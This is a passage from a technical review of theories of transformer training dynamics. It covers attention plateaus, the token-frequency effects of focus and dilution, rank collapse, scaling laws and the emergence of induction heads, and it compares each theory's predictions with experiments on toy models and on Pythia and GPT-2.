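With p = 0.2, this is 1.8 times shorter for d = 64 and 3.3 times shorter for d = 256. The model quickly learns the part of W* that applies to the special vector. Moving attention to the relevant position then lowers the loss, and the extra attention speeds up learning of the rest of W*. Zucchet and colleagues found the gain even when they tested the model on sequences without the special vector. The gain is temporary because the other directions appear less often in training, so the model takes longer to finish learning them.

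### The same task in a transformer trained with Adam

The transformer in the comparison had two layers with four heads each, ordinary query-key attention, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small networks applied to each position separately). Zucchet and colleagues trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They removed layer normalisation, so the regression experiments do not test its effect. They also moved the relevant vector to a new random position in every sequence and marked it with an extra input feature, so the transformer had to find it by content.

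The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. Longer sequences and larger vectors lengthened the plateau, and repeating the relevant vector shortened it, as in the toy model. But the fitted law was

0.76 · T^0.80 · d^1.29 · B^(−0.80).

Doubling the dimension d makes the plateau 1.4 times as long in the toy model and 2.4 times as long in the transformer. Doubling the sequence length T makes it 2.0 times as long in the toy model and 1.7 times as long in the transformer. Sequence length therefore has the larger effect in the toy model, while dimension has the larger effect in the transformer. The gap between the models widens with larger changes. If d grows tenfold, the toy model's law predicts a plateau about 3 times as long, while the transformer's law predicts one almost 20 times as long.

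No power law fitted the transformer's results for repetition across sequences. Plateau length was harder to measure because the loss fell at very different speeds after the initial drop. Zucchet and colleagues used a higher loss threshold for these runs and tuned the learning rate. Repetition still shortened the plateau, and more so for larger d, the trend the toy formula predicts.

### What changes the exponents

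An appendix to the paper varies the optimiser, the task and the architecture separately. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Model and training | Exponent of T | Exponent of d | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Transformer, one layer and one head, SGD | 1.07 | 1.44 | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
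| Transformer, one layer and one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
| Transformer, two layers and four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| Transformer, Adam, relevant vector at a fixed position | 0.29 | 1.22 | × 1.2 | × 2.3 |

Replacing Adam with SGD brings the exponent of T close to the toy model's value. The gradient-flow theory therefore roughly predicts how the number of steps grows with sequence length for a transformer trained with SGD, and the optimiser accounts for much of the mismatch under Adam. SGD is also far slower. For T = 64 and d = 32, the fitted laws give about 81,000 steps with SGD and 1,450 with Adam. Zucchet and colleagues, who tuned both learning rates by hand, found a difference of almost two orders of magnitude on the hardest versions of the task. Adam rescales its steps, so the very small gradients at the start of a long-sequence task probably slow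 it down less.

The exponent of d is even further from the toy model's 0.49 under SGD than under Adam, so the optimiser does not explain the gap. Keeping the relevant vector in one place lowers the exponent only to 1.22, and removing the marker as well lowers it to 1.21. Extra layers and heads barely change the exponent but lengthen the plateau slightly. Quadrupling the number of heads, for example, makes the plateau about 25% longer, though Zucchet and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each model size.

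Even a transformer with one layer and one head has parts that the toy model lacks, including an embedding layer, queries and keys, an MLP and skip connections. One of these may cause the steeper dependence on d, but the ablations do not isolate them. The fixed-position runs all used Adam, so no experiment tested SGD with a fixed position, the combination closest to the toy model.

### Recalling a token from the prompt

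Zucchet and colleagues next replaced the Gaussian vectors with discrete tokens. In their associative recall task, the prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair. After "A K, B M, C R, B", for example, the correct answer is M. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the token. The pairs are new in every sequence, so the model has to read them from the prompt.

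An induction head can solve this task, but it needs two attention layers, both with sparse attention. One layer combines each key with the value that follows it, and a later layer finds the pair that matches the final token. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with Adam and measured how long it took to reach 5% accuracy. The paper's main text includes layer normalisation in these runs, but its table of settings lists none.

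The number of steps followed

0.55 · N_tokens^0.79 · N_pairs^2.25,

where N_tokens is the size of the vocabulary and N_pairs the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the wait 1.7 times, and doubling the number of pairs lengthens it 4.8 times. If vocabulary size plays the role of d and the number of pairs that of T, both exponents are far from the toy model's.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that vocabulary matters less than d did in the regression transformer because skip connections can carry a retrieved token almost unchanged to the output, so the output weights have little to learn. They attribute the large exponent for the number of pairs to the two attention layers, each of which would contribute a separate dependence on sequence length. Adding two such contributions does not quite give the exponent, since two of 0.80, the regression transformer's exponent,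 make 1.6, and two of the toy model's 0.99 make about 2. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

Accuracy rose in a single transition, although two attention layers had to change. The third layer learned to attend to the key next to each value at the same time as the fourth learned to attend to the matching value. In the linear attention staircase, by contrast, heads grew one after another. Neither layer is useful without the other in the recall task, so there is no partial solution for the model to learn first.

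Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition also sped up learning here, as measured on test data without repetition. Repeating the relevant pair within a prompt made learning up to about four times as fast, and drawing the final token more often from a favoured pair of tokens made it about twice as fast.

Too much repetition, however, led to overfitting. If the relevant pair appears several times in a prompt, the model can ignore the final token and answer with the most frequent value, which fails when each pair appears only once. More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but the runs with the most repetition fell behind on the test data, and some began to recover only late in training. The toy theory predicts how fast the training loss falls, so it does not cover this failure.

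### Later evidence from models trained on text

Zucchet and colleagues did not train any models on natural text. Later work has tested parts of their account in language models, including the idea that attention is the bottleneck. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. On simple tasks, such as continuing a string of numbers that has already appeared in the prompt, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between two checkpoints.

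They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance with all the other weights unchanged. The rest of the model was evidently almost ready before the attention was, which matches the order in the toy model. The result is weaker evidence about the plateau as a whole, because most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the earlier one may already be near the end of the plateau.

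The timing was much less regular than the toy law implies. Models of the same size, trained on the same kind of text, learned an ability at very different training steps, and some small models never learned it. A deterministic equation in T and d cannot produce this spread. Larger models also tended to learn earlier.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial data so that they could vary the context length. In one task, each cell in a row of coloured cells depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows multiplied the length of the plateau, and with 512 cells per row the transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. This is direct evidence that the search for the right positions causes the delay. In a second task, each output is the parity (odd or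 even) of a set of input bits. Attending to one bit or to all of them was easier to learn than attending to about half, which complicates the claim that sparser attention takes longer to learn.

In real text, a longer context can instead reduce the number of steps. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that induction heads formed after fewer steps when the context was longer, although after more tokens in total. The regression and recall tasks have one target per sequence, whereas a language model predicts a token at every position, so a longer text also gives it more to learn from in each step.

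A different toy model has predicted a rate in language models more successfully, but for a later stage of training. After the plateau, attention can approach full concentration on one token only if the score difference keeps growing. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) studies how this slows learning. If some inputs leave the best two options nearly tied, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β, where β is the typical size of the scores. Gradient flow then gives dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², where τ is the sum of the learning rates so far. So β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

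Liu and colleagues compared this result with checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open language models. After they subtracted a fitted constant for the loss that more training cannot remove, the exponents were close to 1/3 at every model size. However, a free constant makes such a fit easier, and other theories also derive power laws, from the statistics of the data. In a second check, the scores in some attention heads of the largest Pythia model grew roughly as τ^(1/3), but those of the output layer did not. The derivation assumes gradient flow, but the toy model behaved similarly under Adam. Unlike the exponents for the initial plateau, the value 1/3 does not depend on how the dimension of the data or the length of the sequence enters the equations, which may be why it also appeared in models trained on real text.

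## Theories of learning from tokens, tested on real text

The regression and recall tasks contain no natural language. Other theories predict how the uneven token frequencies of real text affect learning. Chen and colleagues derived such predictions from their one-layer toy model, using artificial token sequences. They then trained the same model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models.

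### A model that has to find the current token

The artificial sequences come from a Markov chain with transition matrix

P = λI + (1 − λ)1πᵀ.

Here λ is the probability that the current token repeats, and π = (π₁, …, π_d) are the frequencies for drawing a new one. The model looks up each token's embedding in a matrix W₀, averages the embeddings with attention, and multiplies the result by a matrix W₁ to get a score for every possible next token. The attention score that token i gives to token j is the entry Φ_ij of

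Φ = W₀W_QW_KᵀW₀ᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The loss counts only the prediction after the last token of a sequence.

In a long sequence, all copies of token j together receive the attention weight

A_ij = π_j exp(Φ_ij) / Σ_k π_k exp(Φ_ik).

If all scores are zero, this weight is π_j for every current token i. The model then makes the same prediction after every token because it has no skip connection, which in an ordinary transformer carries a token's own vector around the attention layer. The model can use the current token only if it learns to attend to it.

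With four tokens of frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and λ = 0.8, a model that gives each token the same probability has a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it learns the frequencies, the loss falls to 0.94. If it also learns to use the current token, the loss can fall to 0.38.

### Focus and dilution in four stages

All weights start as random numbers with a small standard deviation σ. Near this starting point, the embeddings and output weights follow

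dW₀/dt = π(π − 1/d)ᵀW₁ᵀ, dW₁/dt = W₀ᵀπ(π − 1/d)ᵀ,

where π − 1/d means π with 1/d subtracted from every entry. Each matrix drives the growth of the other, as in the two-weight model, and only one direction grows. Its growth rate is ‖π‖ · ‖π − 1/d‖, or 0.37 in the example. After a time proportional to ln(1/σ), all embeddings lie close to a single direction α₁, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. This is condensation. In the example, the frequent token's embedding is now seven times as long as the others. The query and key matrices have hardly changed, because their gradients contain a product of five small weights, while the gradients of W₀ and W₁ contain only one.

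The embeddings and output weights keep growing along this direction until the model predicts the frequencies π after every token. This is a saddle point. W₀ and W₁ have nothing left to gain, but the attention weights now follow

dW_Q/dt = cα₁α₁ᵀW_K, dW_K/dt = cα₁α₁ᵀW_Q,

with c = λκ⁴(πᵀVπ)² / (‖π − 1/d‖ · ‖π‖³) and V = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Here κ is the size of W₀ and W₁ at the saddle. In the example c is about 0.13, so a tenfold increase takes the attention weights 18 units of time, compared with 6 for the embeddings in the first stage. Since c is proportional to λ, tokens that repeat half as often should make the wait about twice as long.

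As W_Q and W_K grow, Φ becomes proportional to ππᵀ, so every token attends more to the frequent one. Chen and colleagues call this focus. It helps when the current token is the frequent one, which in the example has a 94% chance of coming next, but hurts when the current token is rare, because that chance falls to 14%. However, a rare token's scores change only a seventh as much as the frequent token's.

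The third stage weakens this focus. All embeddings still point along α₁, so one number γ_i describes the embedding of token i, and the score it gives to token j is ηγ_iγ_j, where η is the overall strength of attention. Write γ₁ for the frequent token and γ_r for each rare one. Near the saddle, Chen and colleagues prove that

(1 − π₁)γ₁ − (d − 1)π₁γ_r ∝ e^(kt)

for some positive k. The left side is zero as long as the embeddings are proportional to the frequencies, so the formula describes a growing departure from that proportion. Chen and colleagues conclude that γ₁ and γ_r must move in opposite directions. The formula alone does not require this, since both could grow at different speeds. However, their equations also imply that at the saddle the attention term pushes γ₁ up and the other embeddings down by amounts that add up to zero. As γ_r shrinks, the scores ηγ_rγ_j shrink with it, and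 rare tokens attend less to the frequent one. This is dilution.

At this point the model can still distinguish only two kinds of token, the frequent one and the rest. If all the rare tokens are equally common, training can get stuck, because to a first approximation nothing pushes their embeddings off the shared direction. Chen and colleagues therefore took a vocabulary of three tokens and gave the rare ones slightly different frequencies, (1 − π₁)/2 + δ and (1 − π₁)/2 − δ. The growth rates near the sticking point are then

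new directions: Θ(δ), shared direction: at most O(δ²).

For small δ, the embeddings therefore leave the shared direction before much else happens. Halving the difference between the rare tokens should roughly double the wait. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the remaining tokens then go through the same cycle, with the most common of them taking the role of the frequent token, but their proofs cover only one cycle.

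### Four tokens and Adam

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.8 and four tokens with frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. These frequencies fall about fourfold from one token to the next, although the appendix describes them as halving. They generated 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens and trained a model of width 256, whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. The standard rule for this width gives 0.06, which is sixteen times as large. According to the appendix, they used the Adam optimiser with a fixed learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the experiment also tests whether the stages still appear with a different optimiser.

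The stages appeared in the predicted order. The embeddings first grew in one direction while W_Q and W_K kept their random structure. Between steps 350 and 550, all four tokens increasingly attended to the most common one, and the loss dropped. Then the most common token attended more to itself, while the other three attended less to it and their embeddings shrank before growing again in new directions. The pattern repeated with the second most common token, as the embeddings of the two rarest shrank and regrew.

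This test also breaks the theory's assumption that the rare tokens are equally common, or nearly so, because one of them was 19 times as common as another. With these frequencies, no multiple of π − 1/d gives the right probability for all four tokens, so the second-stage saddle does not exist in the exact form used in the proof. The cycle evidently does not depend on that exact form.

It is less obvious why the attention weights changed later than the embeddings under Adam, since sign descent would move both equally fast from the first step. The constant ε in Adam's formula may be the reason. With initial weights of 0.004, a typical gradient for W_Q is below 10⁻¹⁰ by a rough estimate. If ε had its usual value of 10⁻⁸, Adam's first steps for W_Q would be less than about 1% of their full size, while the embeddings took full steps. With initial weights sixteen times larger, as under the standard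 rule, this gradient would be about a million times larger, and ε would not slow the attention weights. A run with standard initial weights would show whether they still change later than the embeddings.

Chen and colleagues do not compare the length of each stage with their formulas, so their results support the predicted shape of the curve and order of learning, but not the predicted rate. They could test how timing responds to an intervention by varying λ, or the gap between the rare tokens.

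### The same model on WikiText and TinyStories

For the real-text runs, Chen and colleagues changed the text but left the simplified model almost unchanged, with one attention layer and no MLP, normalisation or skip connection. They say the settings were consistent with the synthetic runs, which implies they used Adam, but the appendix gives the optimiser only for the synthetic data.

They tracked six tokens on each dataset, the three most frequent and three medium-frequency tokens picked at random. They describe the medium-frequency tokens as having a frequency above 10%. This can't be a share of all tokens, because "continue", one of those they tracked on WikiText, is far rarer.

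The most detailed WikiText result tracks the attention of "continue" at the end of a short sequence that also contains "the", a comma, a whitespace token, "ter" and "end". The attention first became more diluted, then focused on the whitespace token, became diluted again, and finally settled on "continue" itself. The middle of this progression matches the theory, but the beginning does not, because attention in the toy model starts out almost uniform and focuses before any dilution. Chen and colleagues describe four phases, but their theory has no mechanism for the first.

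The embeddings partly matched the theory. On WikiText, the whitespace token's embedding grew throughout training while those of the other tracked tokens shrank for a time, as predicted for the third stage. TinyStories gave similar curves for a test sequence of "the", a comma, "a", "full" and "been". But sometimes even the most frequent tokens shrank. Chen and colleagues attribute this to large differences between batches, since the model saw each document only once. That explanation is plausible but untested, and training with larger batches would be a simple way to check it. The cause matters because the proposed mechanism depends on the frequent token growing while the others shrink. If all embeddings sometimes shrink together, something else may be responsible for at least part of the effect.

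On TinyStories, tokens gradually moved from uniform attention to attending mainly to themselves. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model predicts the next token from the current one, which they take as support for using Markov data as a stand-in for text. Their interpretation agrees with evidence that language models learn single-token statistics before longer patterns. But their architecture would favour this attention pattern anyway, because it has no skip connection and can use the current token only by attending to it. A standard transformer gets the current token through the skip connection, so it can use attention for something else from the start.

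The real-text runs test one level of transfer, the order of learning, on a handful of tokens, and the result is mixed. For real text, Chen and colleagues do not report a staircase in the loss or any durations. They also report no runs in which they changed the token frequencies to see whether focus and dilution changed too, which would be the most direct test because the theory attributes the whole cycle to those frequencies.

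### A two-layer check with AdamW

A year earlier, two of the same authors had analysed a toy model with more of the usual parts. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, include a value matrix W_V and an MLP with weights W₁ and W₂, though they simplify the task to choosing between two labels. When all weights are small, attention is almost uniform, and the loss depends mainly on the product

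E = vW_VW₁W₂,

where v is the sum of all input vectors, with a plus or minus sign for each sequence's label, scaled to length 1. In suitable units of time, Chen and Luo show that

dE/dt ≥ 3E^(4/3).

If E starts positive, it therefore becomes infinite no later than time E(0)^(−1/3). The approximation fails once the weights are large, so real weights do not become infinite, but the formula still limits how long they can stay small. E is a product of three weights of initial size σ, so this limit is proportional to 1/σ. In the later Markov model, by contrast, the early growth involves only two matrices, and the weights stay small for a time proportional to ln(1/σ). In both theories, the other weights move before the attention weights.

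During this escape, the rows of W_V line up with one direction, which is another case of condensation. The proof also assumes that certain products of weights have matching signs. In a synthetic experiment with AdamW, the share of weights that met this condition came close to 100% within 200 steps.

Chen and Luo then assume that W_V, W₁ and W₂ almost stop changing while W_Q and W_K are still tiny. The attention weights now follow

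dW_Q/dt = FW_K, dW_K/dt = FᵀW_Q,

where the matrix F depends on the data and on the other weights. Each direction grows exponentially at its own rate. If the two fastest rates are 1 and 0.5, the faster direction gains a factor of e⁵ ≈ 150 over the other in ten units of time. W_Q and W_K therefore come close to rank one, meaning that a single direction accounts for almost the whole matrix. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse. It corresponds to the growth of attention in the later theory but does not depend on Markov data.

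To check this on real text, they trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText with AdamW and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Unlike the one-layer model, it had skip connections and an MLP in each layer. The next table compares it with an ordinary language model, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

| Setting | WikiText run | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 24 in Pythia-1.4B |
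| Width and heads | 64, with one head | 2,048, with 16 heads, in Pythia-1.4B |
| Layer normalisation | None | In every layer |
| Loss | Last of 2,048 tokens only | Every token |
| Initial standard deviation | 64^(−1.2) ≈ 0.007 | About 0.125 for width 64 |
| Weight decay | Zero | Usually above zero |

In both layers, W_V and the MLP weights condensed quickly while W_Q and W_K hardly changed. The loss then reached a plateau, during which the attention weights began to change and their rank collapsed. Chen and Luo conclude that the two stages also arise in realistic language modelling.

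This is better evidence of transfer than the one-layer runs, since the order stayed the same with AdamW, skip connections and a second layer. But the initial weights were about 18 times smaller than the standard rule gives, and in the theory, both stages follow from small initial weights. In the linear attention experiments of Zhang, Singh and colleagues, larger initial weights shortened the plateaus and eventually removed them. Without a second WikiText run using standard initial weights, we cannot tell whether the two stages come from the text or from the initialisation.

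Computing the loss on only the last token may also favour the theory. At that position, the model starts by averaging over 2,048 tokens, so each token contributes almost nothing until attention learns to select it. Ordinary training also computes the loss at positions near the start of a text, where the average covers only a few tokens and a small change in attention can make a larger difference.

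Chen and Luo defend the assumption of small initial weights by citing studies in which such weights helped transformers learn to reason rather than memorise. They also note that developers have already used this idea when training large models. If more developers do so, the assumption will become more realistic.

### Early weights predicted from word statistics

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculate from the statistics of a real text what the weights should look like early in training, then compare this prediction with the weights a model has learned. Their toy model has several attention layers, skip connections, a causal mask and information about token positions, but no MLPs or normalisation. It uses full matrices with one row and one column per word instead of embeddings, and merges the query and key matrices into a single matrix W.

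Suppose all weights start at zero. Every word then has the same predicted probability, and only the output matrix W_O has a nonzero gradient. The first step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives W_O = ηB̄, where

B̄_ij = P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|.

P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j|i) is the probability that word j comes next, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If word i makes up 1% of the text and word j follows it 20% of the time, the entry is about 0.002. The second step changes the value matrices V, which need a nonzero W_O, and the third step changes the attention matrices, which need both. After s steps, for s larger than a few, the leading terms are approximately

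W_O ≈ sη B̄, V ≈ ½(sη)² Φ̄ᵀB̄ᵀ, W ≈ ⅛(sη)⁴ Q̄.

The matrix Φ̄ records how often one word appears anywhere before another. Q̄ combines Φ̄ with B̄ᵀB̄, whose entries are large for pairs of frequent words that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, B̄ links "red" to "ball" and "truck", B̄ᵀB̄ links "happy" to "sad" and "excited", and Φ̄ links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". At sη = 0.1, the factors in front of the three matrices are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125. Attention comes last, as in the sparse attention model of Zucchet and colleagues.

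The proof allows very small random initial weights as well as zeros, but it covers only the beginning of training. The number of steps times the learning rate, sη, must stay below both 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L), where T is the sequence length and L the number of layers. With T = 200 and L = 3, as in the experiment, the limit is about 0.028, which allows about five steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

Im and colleagues trained this model with SGD on TinyStories, using a vocabulary of 3,000 words. The experiment does not test the theory under Adam. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices differ only in scale. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for all matrices during 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. The match lasted hundreds of times longer than the proof guarantees. A version with 10,000 subword tokens gave similar values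 over 10 passes.

However, the model learned little in those 3,200 steps. With sη = 16, the formula raises the score of a word pair that makes up 1% of the text by only 0.16, which increases the odds of the second word by about 17%. In a more informative run, with a learning rate of 0.05, the loss fell from 8.00, the value when every word is equally likely, to 5.35 over 100 passes. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes, or 960 steps, and above 0.7 after 100. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so neither run tests whether the matrices grow as s, s² and s⁴.

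Im and colleagues also removed the predicted part of each matrix from the model trained at the larger rate and measured the loss again.

| Matrix without its predicted part | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.349 |
| Attention matrix of one layer | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value matrix of one layer | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output matrix | 8.287 |

Removing the part of the output matrix that the theory predicts makes the model do worse than assigning equal probabilities to all words, while removing the predicted part of the attention matrices makes almost no difference. The theory describes the direction of the attention weights well during a period when those weights barely affect the output. Its formulas may no longer hold later, when attention strongly affects the output.

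Im and colleagues tested a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, which its developers trained with Adam. Its weights do not correspond directly to pairs of words, so the researchers fed in each token alone and recorded its vector before and after every layer. From these vectors they built matrices of token-to-token similarity and compared them with matrices calculated from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText. Early in training, the token vectors closely matched the prediction in every layer, and the attention weights did so in every layer except the first. The match weakened as training went on, starting in the earlier layers, but much of it lasted for a long time. Individual heads began to differ from one another earliest in the middle layers. Statistics from FineWeb, another collection of web text, gave similar results for the token vectors.

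This result is unusual because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and no MLPs, while Pythia has MLPs, many heads and a different optimiser. The comparison is indirect, since it averages over heads and measures similarities between tokens rather than the weights themselves. Token frequency influences both sides of the comparison, so a control matrix built from frequencies alone would show how much of the agreement is due to associations between words. The content of the early representations carried over to Pythia. Of the four levels of transfer, this is closest to the order of learning.

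The theory also predicts a different order of learning from that of Chen and colleagues. In their model, the first gradient contains only single-token frequencies, because attention averages over the whole sequence and no skip connection preserves the current token. Im and colleagues include a skip connection that carries the current word directly to the output matrix, so word pairs enter at the first step. Real transformers have the skip connection, which supports the second account. But their embeddings are also much smaller than the vocabulary, so two matrices have to grow together. If both start small, the strongest direction in B̄ grows fastest. Common words dominate that direction because B̄ weights every pair by frequency, so the model could still learn single-token frequencies first. Leaving these embeddings out of the theory may therefore change the predicted order, just as merging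 keys and queries changed the loss curve in linear attention.

### A scaling-law theory and its qualitative tests

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as developers increase model size, training data or computing power. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) derives such a law for transformers with many layers, but simplifies the training. The theory assumes a squared-error loss and a very wide model whose weights hardly move from their initial values, so the model behaves almost like a linear one. This setting, known as the lazy regime, rules out condensation, in which small weights grow far beyond their initial size and change direction.

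With n training examples and a noise level ξ in the data, some error above the unavoidable minimum remains even after long training. This excess error is about ξ²/n. To reach it, Yang's proof uses a model with about n³ parameters and a training time of about n³/ξ², ignoring logarithms. Compute C is the product of model size, training time and batch size. Since a batch contains at most n examples, C is about n⁷/ξ². Below that amount, the excess error falls exponentially with compute, roughly as exp(−αξ²C/n⁷) for a constant α. If the dataset grows along with compute, then n ≈ (ξ²C)^(1/7), and the excess error is

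ξ²/n ≈ ξ^(12/7) C^(−1/7).

The exponent 1/7 thus depends on the conditions of the proof. The proof requires n³ parameters, which is a billion for a thousand examples, before constant factors. The width of the MLPs must also grow exponentially with the length of the token vectors. Yang notes that the seventh power depends partly on a convention for averaging the loss.

Yang trained four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) on up to 2 million TinyStories texts, and six Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on up to 16 million tokens of WikiText, using AdamW and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Yang states that the experiments test the theory's qualitative predictions rather than its exponents, because the theorems concern a different loss. The predictions are that an early, fast phase gives way to a slower one, and that adding data stops helping if the added data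 is noisy enough. The GPT-2 runs fine-tuned existing models, although the theory starts from random weights.

In the GPT-2 runs with little compute, longer training on less data gave a lower loss than shorter training on more data using the same compute. With more compute, the reverse was true. One would expect this if optimisation limits the loss at first and the amount of data limits it later.

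Yang also examined the loss curve of the smallest Pythia model on a fixed set of 16 million tokens. An exponential fitted the first quarter of the curve and a power law the second half, with an exponent of −0.087 instead of −1/7 ≈ −0.143. Halving the excess error would take almost 3,000 times as much compute with the fitted exponent, compared with 128 times for −1/7. But the comparison doesn't suit the theory well, because Yang's own formula gives an exponential fall to a constant level for a fixed dataset, and the power law applies only if the dataset grows with compute. A fit across the Pythia models, using the best loss at each level of compute, gave an exponent of −0.120, closer to −1/7. Also, because the two ends of the curve were fitted separately, many other curves that fall quickly and then slowly would pass the same test.

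The dependence on data alone is further from the prediction. In the theory, the excess error falls as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. In a joint fit to the Pythia results, the part of the loss that depends on data fell as n^(−0.34), or about 21% per doubling. Yang compares this exponent with a published estimate of 0.28 for other language models, which is much closer to it than the theory's value of 1.

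In the noise experiments, Yang divided the largest training set into four parts and replaced a larger share of tokens in each successive part, using either a special mask token or random tokens. Yang then trained on one, two, three or all four parts. If the noise variance ξ² grows more slowly than the dataset size n, more data should still help, but less than with clean text. If ξ² grows in proportion to n, the noise part of the error should stop falling, and if it grows faster, that part should rise. The Pythia runs in the table use the 410-million-parameter model, and the GPT-2 runs use the 355-million-parameter model.

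| Model | Growth of noise | Replacement | Loss with one part | Loss with all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Clean text | None | 1.59 | 1.44 |
| GPT-2 | Slower than the data | Mask | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| GPT-2 | Slower than the data | Random | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Pythia | Clean text | None | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| Pythia | In proportion to the data | Mask | 4.08 | 3.76 |
| Pythia | In proportion to the data | Random | 3.92 | 4.02 |
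| Pythia | Faster than the data | Mask | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Pythia | Faster than the data | Random | 3.98 | 4.03 |

GPT-2 kept improving with more data, as predicted. The predicted slowdown did not appear in the masked runs, where the loss fell by 0.15, exactly as much as with clean text. In the Pythia runs where noise grew in proportion to the data, the gap to clean text shrank from 1.27 to 1.07 with mask tokens, levelling off towards the end, but grew from 1.11 to 1.33 with random tokens. Yang suggests that random tokens act as stronger noise than their share of the text implies. With the fastest-growing noise, the gap ended larger than it began for both kinds of replacement, although it did not rise steadily.

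The table also suggests how much the results vary by chance. Both Pythia noise schedules replace 5% of the tokens in the first part, so runs with the same kind of replacement should start from about the same loss. Their starting losses differ by 0.10 with mask tokens and by 0.06 with random ones. The increases in loss under the fastest-growing noise, 0.08 and 0.05, are no larger than these differences, so it would take repeated runs to confirm that more data made these models worse.

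## When induction heads form

Theorists have tried to predict when induction heads appear during training. An induction head is a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It is a useful test case because researchers can detect it both in toy models with a handful of weights and in language models with billions.

### How two layers copy from the context

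Suppose a model has read "Ada Lovelace wrote to Ada", with each word as one token. "Lovelace" is a good guess for the next word. One attention layer cannot easily find it, because the vector for "Lovelace" contains nothing that connects it to "Ada", but two layers can. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies that position's token into its own vector, so the vector at "Lovelace" now also contains "Ada". In the second layer, the query of the final "Ada" matches the "Ada" stored at "Lovelace", and the layer copies "Lovelace" as the next word.

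Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, write the result as

prediction = Σ_s x_s · softmax_s(x_Lᵀ W* x_{s−1}), for s from 2 to L − 1.

Here x_s is the token at position s, L is the current position, and the matrix W* determines how much weight the head gives to matching tokens. If the tokens are one-hot vectors and W* is c times the identity matrix, "Lovelace" gets the score c, while "wrote" and "to" get zero. With c = 1, "Lovelace" receives 58% of the attention, and with c = 5 it receives 98.7%. If "Ada" had already appeared twice, followed by a different word each time, the head would split its attention equally between those two words.

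Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly and early in the training of language models of any size with at least two layers. As the heads form, the loss falls sharply, making a visible bump in the loss curve, and in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. The timing does not prove this, and others dispute it. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute learning from labelled examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

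Olsson and colleagues detect induction heads by giving the model the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row. General language statistics don't help predict random tokens, but during the repeat the model can copy from the first pass. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current one in the first pass.

### Four phases in a mixed task

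An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using the same rule in every text. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why transformers learn such rules before induction heads. They gave a toy model a target with two outputs,

(α/(1 + α)) · x_{L−2} and (1/(1 + α)) · IH(x₁, …, x_L).

The first output is a 4-gram rule that copies the token two places before the current one. IH is the induction formula above, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Each token is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so W* is also a single number, which Wang and colleagues write as w*².

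The toy model has two attention layers, no MLPs and six trainable weights. The first layer has one head, which uses position but not content. Its score for a token falls linearly with distance, at a learned rate. In the second layer, another positional head handles the 4-gram part, and a head that compares content handles the induction part. Wang and colleagues analyse gradient flow on the squared error, with every weight starting at the same small value σ.

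They also train the layers one after the other. While only the first layer trains, its rate grows without limit, so the head ends up attending to the previous token alone. The four phases occur afterwards, in the second layer:

- The model quickly learns the 4-gram part. Its loss falls by at least 99%, while the loss on the induction part falls by at most 1%.
- The induction part stays on a plateau.
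- The induction head emerges, and the loss on its part drops.
- Both parts converge, the induction part exponentially and the 4-gram part more slowly, with a loss of at most order 1/t.

The plateau and the emergence together take a time proportional to

(1 + α)² L ln(1/σ) / w*².

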